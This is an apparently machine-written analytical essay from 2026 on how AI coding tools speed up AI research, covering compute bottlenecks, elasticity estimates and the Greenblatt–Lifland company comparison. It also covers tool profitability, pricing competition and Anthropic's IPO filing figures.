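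Economists' usual models include part of this problem. In the formula that Greenblatt and Lifland's comparison implied, for instance, each extra person adds less than the one before. But the formula has no upper limit, so a large enough staff could make research go at any speed. Trammell finds this implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory, they won't double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Trammell therefore proposes that

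effective research effort = the smaller of (total effort, the amount that can usefully work in parallel)

The second quantity depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology. It includes simulators that let engineers test many changes to a factory at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

Faster coding can speed up research only so much, partly because some steps have to follow others, whether people or agents do them. More agents can work on other questions in the meantime, but only faster chips or better methods can shorten a series of experiments in which each depends on the one before.

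The other reason is coordination. This is in some ways easier for agents than for people, since new copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can read every experiment log without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain when machines take over from human researchers. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

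If AI fully automates research and the number of AI researchers grows very fast, the outcome depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the total research effort, it never limits progress. If it rises more slowly than the effort but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, though less sharply. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case applies to AI research. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to find the point at which additional agents mostly duplicate work.

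The maximum speedup varies by task. Sumner was able to use dozens of copies of Claude at once to translate Bun because the program was already divided into files and had thorough tests. Open research questions are seldom this easy to divide, and for now a person usually has to divide them.

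## How computing power limits what faster researchers achieve

Researchers who plan and code their experiments faster still have to run them on a limited supply of chips, so algorithmic progress speeds up by less than their planning and coding do. Overall progress in model capabilities speeds up by even less, because it also comes from training models with more compute, which faster coding doesn't provide.

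### From researcher uplift to overall progress

Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research about Anthropic's reported fourfold productivity gain includes a rough formula for the first of these losses:

algorithmic progress = U^0.55 × C^0.45

U is the researcher uplift, and C is how many times as much compute the researchers have for experiments. The exponents add up to one because researchers working X times as fast with X times the compute could do everything they do now X times as fast. The formula gives the speed of progress at one moment, so it leaves out the possibility that good ideas become harder to find.

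Greenblatt also estimates that better algorithms supply about two thirds of overall AI progress, and larger training runs the other third. If training runs keep growing at the same rate as before,

overall progress = 2/3 × algorithmic progress + 1/3

Kwa's simplest reading of Anthropic's eightfold increase in code output gave an uplift of 2.83. If compute for experiments doesn't increase (C = 1), algorithms improve 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast, and overall AI progress is about 1.5 times as fast.

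Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible too, with the exponent for compute changing to match. This makes a large difference to overall progress:

| Researcher uplift | Labour exponent 0.3 | Labour exponent 0.55 | Labour exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.22 |
| 2.83 | 1.24 | 1.51 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |
| Uplift needed to double overall progress | 21 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

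The share of progress that comes from algorithms matters less. *My picture of the present in AI* puts it at perhaps 60% or 80%. With an uplift of 2.83 and the middle exponent, overall progress would be 1.46 times as fast as before at a 60% share and 1.62 times as fast at 80%.

The exponents can be estimated from budgets, because in a formula of this type, a company that spends optimally gives each input a share of the budget equal to its exponent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this rule to get an exponent of 0.7 for labour, which accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development in American statistics. AI companies probably spend a much larger share of their research budgets on equipment than the average laboratory does, which would point to a lower exponent for labour.

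Anthropic's estimate was more pessimistic. In April 2026 it wrote that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed. It had reported a fourfold gain, so the required uplift would be about 40, which would imply a labour exponent of only 0.25. Greenblatt was very sceptical and noted that the model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, would require an uplift of about eight. The disagreement may be partly about how large the current uplift is. If it was close to Greenblatt's guess of 1.55, the required uplift would be about 16 and the implied exponent 0.33.

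In practice, C rises above 1. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. Some of the growth in spending would have happened without coding tools, but Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that faster researchers give a company a strong reason to buy them more compute.

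Coding agents also use compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats the compute that runs AI researchers and the compute that runs their experiments as separate inputs, either of which can run short. By Greenblatt's formula, a company that moved a tenth of its experiment compute to running agents would lose about 5% of its algorithmic progress, a small loss compared with a twofold uplift.

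### Whether more thinking can replace compute

Greenblatt's formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, s, is 1. Researchers with plenty of time can then always make up for a shortage of compute, for example by thinking harder about which experiment to run, though each further gain in speed helps less. If s is below 1, there is a ceiling. Keeping the weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the general formula for a fixed amount of compute is

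algorithmic progress = [0.55·U^r + 0.45]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

| s | Uplift of 2.83 | Uplift of 50 | Unlimited uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 8.6 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.89 | 19 | no limit |

For today's coding tools, an s of 0.5 gives almost the same result as an s of 2. With AI that could do a researcher's whole job, algorithms would improve about twice as fast if s is 0.5 and about 20 times as fast if s is 2. At s = 0.5, overall progress could never double, however fast the researchers became, because algorithms would improve at most 2.2 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress only 1.8-fold.

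Greenblatt and Lifland's comparison of imaginary companies was an attempt to settle this by intuition. All three companies have the same total compute, 10 million years' work by a single H100 (a chip that Nvidia makes for AI), but very different amounts of labour:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
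| Quality of staff | typical of a leading AI company today | a mixture, including some of the best | all as good as the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles an AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over its research. AutomatedCorp's AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people.

SlowCorp would presumably achieve far less in its week than NormalCorp in its year, despite having as much compute in total. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is at least as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, so they expect AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and probably about 20 times. Anyone who doubts this has to explain why losing so much labour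 would slow a company far more than gaining as much would speed it up.

A low elasticity would explain it. At s = 1, with the comparison's assumed discounts for larger staff, the steps from SlowCorp to NormalCorp and from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp each multiply progress by about 16, before counting the quality of the staff. At s = 0.5, the first step multiplies progress by 85, while the second only doubles it. Labour is then the scarce input for SlowCorp and compute is the scarce input for AutomatedCorp, while NormalCorp is close to the point where the scarce input changes from labour to compute.

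Greenblatt and Lifland think it would be a strange coincidence if today's companies were at the point where faster researchers stop helping. Aliens who thought 50 times slower than people could wrongly use the same argument to conclude that working at human speed wouldn't help them. Companies' attempts to balance their spending on staff and chips might explain such a coincidence. Greenblatt replies that research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since the early 2010s without staff or chips becoming useless, so their usefulness can't depend on a very precise balance.

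Readers raised two objections that seem stronger, one of which was that people can't adapt immediately to a completely different mix of labour and compute. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, and nobody trained in today's methods would know what to do with them. A company that had always worked this way would have automated its choice of settings and learned to finish huge training runs in a day. SlowCorp looks so weak partly because people imagine it with habits that don't suit it, which makes labour seem more important than it is.

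The other objection was that raw compute is the wrong thing to count. Researchers learn most from experiments close in size to the models they want to build, and these experiments have grown along with the compute. If nobody since 2012 had been allowed to run an experiment larger than the ones of that year, extra compute might have stopped helping long ago. Greenblatt answered that an automated company could aim for a smaller final model, which would leave it enough compute for many experiments close to that size. Greenblatt estimated that using a thousandth of the training compute would set the company back by just over four years of algorithmic progress, which it could soon make up if research really went much faster. The reader who raised the objection found this strategy plausible.

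### Two estimates from company data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure s from what AI companies buy. If compute can easily replace researchers, a company should buy much more of it per researcher when it becomes cheaper relative to wages. If the company always divides its budget in the best way,

growth in compute per researcher = (growth in wages relative to the price of compute)^s

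They collected staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, for various years between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper, and compute per researcher rose even faster than its relative price fell. They estimated s at 2.58, which means that when the relative price of compute falls tenfold, a company uses about 380 times as much of it per researcher. On this estimate, labour can replace compute very well.

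Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation with near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute. They counted these experiments by dividing a company's research compute by the compute it used to train its models. Training runs have grown so quickly that an experiment of nearly full size costs more than it used to, despite cheaper chips. Yet companies have spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. When something gets more expensive, people usually spend a larger share of their budget on it only if they have no good replacement. This time the estimate of s was −0.10. In economic theory, s can't be below zero, but the estimate's margin of error includes zero. If s were zero, faster researchers would achieve nothing extra without more experiments.

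The second estimate fits the critics' view, but its data are very weak. Companies rarely disclose their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, even though this number is one of the two inputs they want to compare. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate "badly wrong".

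The first estimate is also fairly uncertain. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1, when they adjusted the price of compute. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and the analysis has only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Theorists have not resolved the question since. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, mentions that experiment compute might be hard to replace but leaves this out of its model.

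### Ways to learn more from the same compute

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about how they would cope with a shortage of compute. The researchers had to imagine their company replacing each employee with 30 digital copies, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. In this scenario, the compute for experiments and training would keep growing as it had in recent years, and the company would have enough additional compute to run the copies.

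Most of them said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said experiments were already queued for compute. Their estimates for the pace of AI progress still ranged from about 2 to 20 times the normal rate. One expected three years' worth of progress in two years, and another expected 60 years' worth in three.

Greenblatt's formula, with the same discount for extra staff as in AutomatedCorp's case, gives overall progress about eight times as fast, but only 1.8 times as fast at s = 0.5. Nearly all the researchers' estimates are higher than 1.8, so these five evidently thought clever people could get around much of the shortage of computing power. But the interviewers found them through their own professional contacts, and Forethought believes their views best represent researchers who expect fast progress.

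The interviewers also asked how much particular savings would speed up the experimental part of a project:

| Saving | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 | Researcher 4 | Researcher 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bugs | 30% | 1.5–2 times | 2–5 times | 2–5 times | 5% |
| Better-designed experiments | 15% | less than no bugs | 2–4 times | 2–5 times | 10–15% |
| Smaller experiments wherever possible | 5% | more than no bugs | 10 times | "massively" | 15–20% |

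These answers differ so much that their average would mean little. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a bug. Researchers waste experiments through programming errors, but also by asking questions they recognise as misguided only after seeing the results. Coding tools may catch the errors but not the misguided questions. Bugs waste the most compute in areas such as reinforcement learning, where they are common. They waste little in the largest training runs because researchers have usually removed them at a smaller scale first.

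The researchers also disagreed about experiment design. One thought competent people already choose experiments about as well as the noisy results allow. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so AI that recognised them in advance could help a lot. AI could also monitor every experiment constantly and stop the hopeless ones early.

Such savings act like an increase in C. Suppose bugs ruin a third of a company's experiments and AI prevents all of those bugs. The company then gets 1.5 times as many useful results from the same chips, and algorithms improve 1.5^0.45 = 1.2 times as fast. Kwa's calculation of researcher uplift leaves this effect out because it includes only the time people save on coding. With an uplift of 2.83, preventing the bugs would make overall progress 1.75 times as fast instead of 1.5 times.

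Faster coding should help most with small experiments. According to Forethought's interviewees, writing the code for a small experiment often takes longer than running it, so researchers who code faster can try many more ideas with little compute. If a full-size test uses 100 units of compute and a small one uses 1, testing 50 ideas at full size uses 5,000 units. Testing all 50 at small size and only the best five at full size uses 550. But companies already work this way, so AI can save more compute only by making the small tests smaller or more reliable.

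Some work requires few large experiments. One interviewee gave the examples of improving a model's scaffold and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning uses only a small fraction of a company's compute, and this researcher thought a shortage of talent limited it more than a shortage of chips did. An AI company with many more programmers, or much faster ones, could therefore soon produce a lot of specialised models.

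### Methods that only work at large scale

A small experiment is useful only if its result also holds for a large model, and often it doesn't. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A method can also fail on small models but work on large ones. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of training on people's ratings of a model's answers, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. Researchers with only small models might have tried the method, seen no benefit and given it up.

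Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, described in an article in Epoch AI's newsletter, show how much scale can matter. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times as large. If the trend continued up to 10^23 operations, modern transformers would be more than 20,000 times as efficient as LSTMs.

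Most of that gain would come from two changes: the switch to the transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and the amount of training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the old balance as the one important setting that developers had got wrong. Since both changes become more valuable in larger training runs, part of what people count as algorithmic progress may be a delayed benefit of more training compute. Faster researchers could not have achieved that part sooner without larger training runs. But Gundlach and colleagues could run experiments only up to 10^18 operations, so they had to extrapolate the trend over another factor of 100,000 in compute.

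Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains how companies could correct for this. In an invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025, and a better one with 3 × 10^25 operations and newer algorithms in 2026. The second model would have needed 10^26 operations with the 2025 algorithms, so the newer ones appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company tested the newer algorithms at the 2025 scale, they might be only 2.5 times as efficient. The rest of the apparent gain would have come from the larger training run.

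Davidson thinks the error is small, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. The error would be larger for outside estimates that cover many years. If correcting it lowered research's share of overall progress from two thirds to half, an uplift of 2.83 would make overall progress 1.39 times as fast instead of 1.5 times.

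### What has driven recent progress

Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability fell threefold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a sixfold fall. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a 16- to 60-fold fall, but only for matching abilities that other models already had. Catching up is easier, partly because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute.

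Epoch AI's article gives a guess of about tenfold a year for the true rate of algorithmic improvement, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and 50-fold. If training compute grows 3.2-fold a year, a tenfold improvement in algorithms supplies two thirds of the growth in effective compute, matching Greenblatt's figure. Algorithms would supply 38% of the growth at twofold a year and 77% at 50-fold. An uplift of 2.83 would then make overall progress 1.3 times as fast in the first case and 1.6 times as fast in the second.

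New algorithms can hardly explain a tenfold improvement every year. At that rate, training would have become about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet their designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI's article suggests that better data explains much of the rest. Developers now filter their training text carefully, have other models write some of it, and pay for many automatically scored practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The article favours this explanation especially for the past year, because models improved even though training compute grew little.

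Coding tools are probably more useful if AI progress depends on better training data than if it depends on new model designs. Building practice tasks and the programs that score them is mostly programming, which a coding agent can do. A company still needs computing power to train models on the tasks and find out which ones help. The transformer becomes more valuable at larger scale, but nobody knows whether good data does too.

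Figures from Anthropic also suggest that training compute has mattered less than many people thought. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan (2026) reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including reinforcement learning. Kaplan credited rapid algorithmic progress. A reader replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the very largest models could have used more, because Kaplan said only "most".

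Kaplan's data also indicate that reinforcement learning, the stage of training after pretraining, can produce large gains even when pretraining does not improve. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), this loss was almost the same for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, but their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result.

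If algorithms and data supply more than two thirds of progress, the same uplift speeds up overall progress more. At a share of 90%, an uplift of 2.83 would make overall progress 1.69 times as fast. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, expects that as AI does more of the research on algorithms, models could improve faster even without much larger training runs, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

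Kaplan and McCandlish both still regard compute as essential to research. Training a model can take far less compute than the experiments needed to learn how to train it, and Kaplan's figure covers only the training. But if Anthropic's final training runs stay fairly small while its compute spending grows fourfold a year, each nearly full-size experiment will use a smaller share of the company's compute. Its researchers could run more of these experiments every year, unless all the new chips go to serving customers.

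## What makes AI coding tools profitable

An AI company can keep buying chips only as long as customers or investors pay for them. Customers have a reason to keep paying for a coding tool if it saves them more than it costs, including the time they spend supervising it. For one task, the customer's expected gain is

gain = p·T·w − h·w − c

Here p is the chance that the tool succeeds, T is the hours of work a success saves, w is the hourly cost of labour, h is the hours someone spends instructing the tool and checking its work, and c is the fee. The tool is worth using when the gain is positive.

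### Reliability, checking and price

Suppose an AI coding tool saves an engineer four hours when it succeeds, the engineer costs $100 an hour, instructing the tool and checking its work take one hour, and the fee is $20. The expected gain per task is $160 if the tool succeeds 70% of the time, but zero if it succeeds 30% of the time, because the average labour saving of $120 then only covers the engineer's hour and the fee.

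The lowest success rate at which the tool is worth using is

p = h/T + c/(T·w)

which in this example is 0.25 + 0.05. Even a free tool would have to succeed more than a quarter of the time, since most of the cost is the engineer's hour. A lower fee therefore helps the customer less than better or more easily checked work:

| Change | Expected gain per task |
|---|---|
| None | $160 |
| The fee falls from $20 to $10 | $170 |
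| The tool becomes free | $180 |
| The success rate rises from 70% to 80% | $200 |
| Instructing and checking take half an hour | $210 |

Real fees can be an even smaller fraction of wages. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts the price of a one-hour coding task at $0.30 with Anthropic's tools and $30 with a person. If each task also needs six minutes of supervision, which costs $3 at the same wage, the tool breaks even at a success rate of 11%. The fee accounts for one percentage point of that rate, and supervision for the other ten.

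The formula leaves out mistakes that nobody notices at first. If 5% of the apparent successes in the first example contain an error that later takes 20 hours to fix, the expected cost is $70 per task, more than three times the fee. A customer may therefore prefer a more expensive model if it makes fewer hidden mistakes.

Faster checking also makes harder tasks worth delegating. If automatic tests cut the engineer's part of the four-hour task to six minutes, the tool is worth trying at any success rate above 7.5%. The fee is then two thirds of the cost of an attempt, so price matters most to customers who can already check the tool's work quickly.

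METR's time-horizon curve can be used to work out which tasks to delegate. Let H be the horizon, and set the slope of the curve to 1 for simplicity, so that the chance of success is H/(T + H). If supervision takes a fraction k of the time the task would take by hand, and the fee is negligible, then

most profitable task length = H·(1/√k − 1)

expected gain on such a task = w·H·(1 − √k)²

With a horizon of four hours and k = 1/4, the most profitable tasks are four hours long. The agent completes half of them, for an expected gain of $100 each. With k = 1/16, the most profitable tasks are 12 hours long, and although the agent completes only a quarter of them, the expected gain is $225 each. Doubling the horizon without making supervision cheaper would raise the gain from $100 to only $200. These figures probably overstate the gain from long tasks, since a large change can take much longer to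 check than several small ones of the same total size.

These calculations all assume that the customer would otherwise have paid someone to do the work. For a Cadillac task, the right number is the result's value to the customer, which may be far below T·w. Saved hours also don't reduce a company's costs unless it hires fewer people. If its engineers produce more instead, the company pays for AI on top of the same payroll.

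This may partly explain why many companies feel they are paying too much. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". The survey covered AI in general, though, and checking is easier to automate for coding than for most other uses.

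### GitHub's rewrite

In 2026, GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in more than 800,000 lines of Rust. The work took about three and a half months, according to the newsletter Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

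Assuming a rate of $100 an hour, three and a half months of one engineer's time costs about $60,000, which brings the total to $180,000. A team of five working 1,800 hours each over a year would cost $900,000. By this rough estimate, the project was worth starting if it had more than a 20% chance of success. If colleagues put in another 1,200 hours, the total rises to $300,000 and the required chance to 33%.

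The AI bill is two thirds of the $180,000, compared with a sixth of the cost of the four-hour task. When one person supervises agents that do the work of a team, the customer pays much less for labour and much more for the model, and so has a stronger reason to look for a cheaper model.

GitHub's gain is harder to estimate because the team might never have spent a year on the rewrite by hand, just as Sumner's team would not have translated Bun by hand. If the new software is worth $250,000 to GitHub, the gain is $70,000, not the $720,000 calculated from the saved labour. The project also has some value as an advertisement, since GitHub sells the agent it was rebuilding.

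### The cost of serving a task

Anthropic and its competitors charge by the token. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, lists these prices per million tokens: $2 for input and $10 for output with Sonnet 5.5, $4 and $20 with Opus 5.5, and $10 and $50 with Fable 5.1.

An agent uses many more tokens than a chat assistant because it calls the model again after every step, and each call includes the instructions, files and results so far. A task with 40 calls, each averaging 50,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, would use 2 million tokens of input and 40,000 of output. That would cost $4.40 with Sonnet, $8.80 with Opus and $22 with Fable. About nine tenths of the bill is for input, but the real bill would be lower because much of the input is repeated from earlier calls, and Anthropic charges less for reused input.

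With metered pricing, the seller earns more when customers delegate more, but customers can't easily predict their bills. A flat subscription makes the bill predictable, but the seller earns nothing extra from heavier use. Subscribers pay nothing for an additional task, so it makes sense for them to try even tasks that will probably fail, and the people who use agents most have the strongest reason to subscribe.

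Anthropic's individual plans cost $20, $100 or $200 a month. Suppose serving the Opus task costs the company half of its metered price, or $4.40. A subscriber on the $200 plan who runs three such tasks on each of 21 working days costs $277 to serve, a loss of $77. A subscriber on the $20 plan who runs two a month costs $8.80 to serve, a profit of $11.20. The company would need seven light users to make up for one heavy user.

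Anthropic therefore limits how much each plan includes and charges for use beyond the limit. Its standard self-service plan for large organisations costs $20 per person, plus metered charges for all use of the models. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue from metered use and 21% from subscriptions.

The seller also has to recover the cost of developing the model, which is the same however many people use it:

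profit = n·(P − m) − F

where n is the number of tasks, P is the price of a task, m is the cost of serving it and F is the cost of development. If P − m is $4.40 and development cost $1 billion, the company breaks even after about 227 million tasks. Spread over a year, that is 19 million tasks a month. If a better model replaces this one after three months, it has to be 76 million a month. Faster progress thus makes each model harder to pay for, unless customers also use the models much more or the research behind one model makes the next one cheaper to develop.

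### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a company sells shares to the public, offered the first detailed view of these costs at a leading AI company. Anthropic filed it on October 26 and added the third quarter a week later. The main figures for 2026 are:

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted margin |
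|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion | −13% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | $1.0 billion | 19% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$0.6 billion | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out the cost of paying staff in shares, as well as charitable contributions that involve no cash.

Anthropic's finances improved very quickly. In the first quarter of 2025, it spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue, so each dollar of compute brought in about 40 cents (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*, an issue of an industry newsletter). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) shows that a dollar of compute still brought in less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025.

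The improvement stopped in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue grew 47%, after 144% in the quarter before, and the company made an operating loss again. Anthropic gave two reasons, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It had spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts, and it had recorded a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' donations. Without the donations, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The short-term compute is more relevant to the future of coding tools, because a company that underestimates demand can lose much of its margin by having to buy compute this way.

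Serving customers appears to be very profitable. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, mostly for research and development, with an estimated share of less than a third going to serving customers. By that estimate, less than $3 billion of compute supported $16.3 billion of revenue, or at least $5.40 of revenue for each dollar of compute, before staff and other selling costs. Nearly half of the revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). However, Anthropic's overall margin is thin mainly because of the cost of developing better models.

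It is uncertain how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from coding. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest driver of the company's growth and says the product's sales had passed $2.5 billion a year by February 2026. Anthropic's total revenue that quarter was equivalent to about $19 billion a year, so Claude Code brought in roughly an eighth of it. Coding as a whole must account for more, because other companies pay for Claude by the token and build it into their own coding tools. The $2.5 billion figure also predates the steepest growth in Anthropic's revenue.

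Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Companies would be unlikely to do this if they thought the tools were useless. But many could still be experimenting, and some may not have worked out what their employees' use of AI is worth.

### Why customers may keep most of the gain

A tool that saves a customer $180 does not let the seller charge $180, because the customer can choose another tool. If both tools take the same time to supervise,

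highest price = T·w·(p − q) + d

where q is the rival's success rate and d is its fee. In the four-hour example, suppose the better tool succeeds 70% of the time and a rival succeeds 60% of the time for $5. The better tool can charge at most $45, so the customer keeps at least $135 of the $180. The seller is in effect charging only for ten percentage points of reliability.

| Rival's success rate | Highest price for the better tool | Share of the $180 that the customer keeps |
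|---|---|---|
| 30% | $165 | 8% |
| 60% | $45 | 75% |
| 65% | $25 | 86% |

A company could therefore keep nearly all of the gain if its lead is large, but little if its lead is small. Todd expects fierce competition from open-source models to hold prices below what the tools are worth.

Some of this competition comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Customers can run these models on rented chips or choose between companies that host them, so the developer can't charge much for access. Cursor, the company behind the code editor that METR's developers used, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The American provider Fireworks offers the newer Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and keeps none of the customer's data, which removes one common objection to Chinese models. Cursor can therefore pay Anthropic less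 while keeping its own customers.

OpenAI also competes on price. Sacra calls its price cuts aggressive and reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed in the week ending August 18 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between models. Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Token counts favour cheap models, so the ranking is weak evidence of which company earns more. Many companies buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work to whichever currently has the better model. Parekh also expects OpenAI to consider Anthropic's published margins when setting its prices.

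Lower prices have had a small effect on Anthropic's revenue so far. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because customers used the models much more.

The owners of chips may also take part of the gain. Compute usually gets about 30% cheaper each year, but Todd, writing in the spring of 2026, found that rental prices had risen 30% in four months. An H100 then cost about $2 an hour and could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, so each worker cost about 20 cents an hour. If AI could do the whole job of an office worker who costs $50 an hour, companies would bid far more for the same chip, and Todd thinks its price could rise towards $50 an hour. Customers and AI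 companies would then keep less of the gain, except for AI companies that had already secured chips at a lower price.

### From revenue to more compute

Coding tools can speed up AI research even if they save researchers no time. Customers pay for the tools, the company spends the money on compute, and researchers use the compute for experiments that lead to better tools. This feedback loop works with any profitable AI product, but coding tools are important to it because programmers adopted agents early and use many tokens.

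Anthropic's compute spending has risen closely with its revenue. According to its accounts, revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third and spending on compute rose by $4.3 billion, about 80 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. Some of that compute served the new customers, and because short-term compute is more expensive, the company's capacity grew less than its spending.

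By Greenblatt's formula, doubling the compute for experiments makes algorithms improve 1.37 times as fast. Researchers would need an uplift of 1.76 to get the same speedup without more compute, which is well within the range of estimates for today's tools. If a company can double its research compute with the money from coding tools, that money may therefore matter about as much to research as the time the tools save.

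Investors can fund compute long before customers pay for it. Anthropic's business generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026. In November, the company sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion. That is about 12 times the cash the business generated in those nine months. How much compute Anthropic can buy therefore depends heavily on what investors expect it to earn later, and good sales of coding tools raise those expectations.

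The feedback can also work in reverse. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all on compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months from September 30, 2026. Its customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers can leave at any time. Tully calculates that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of the largest contracts by value.

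Anthropic earned $1.72 of revenue for each dollar of compute in the third quarter. To keep that ratio with $69.8 billion of compute, it would need about $120 billion of revenue, 50% more than the annual rate of $80 billion that Sacra estimates it was earning at the end of October. If a rival's better or cheaper model took away its customers, Anthropic would still have to pay for much of the compute. It could use the idle chips for research, but only as long as investors were willing to cover the loss.

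### Customers or research

A chip can't answer a customer's request and run an experiment at the same time. Anthropic has used most of its compute for research, although a dollar of compute spent serving customers has brought in more than five dollars.

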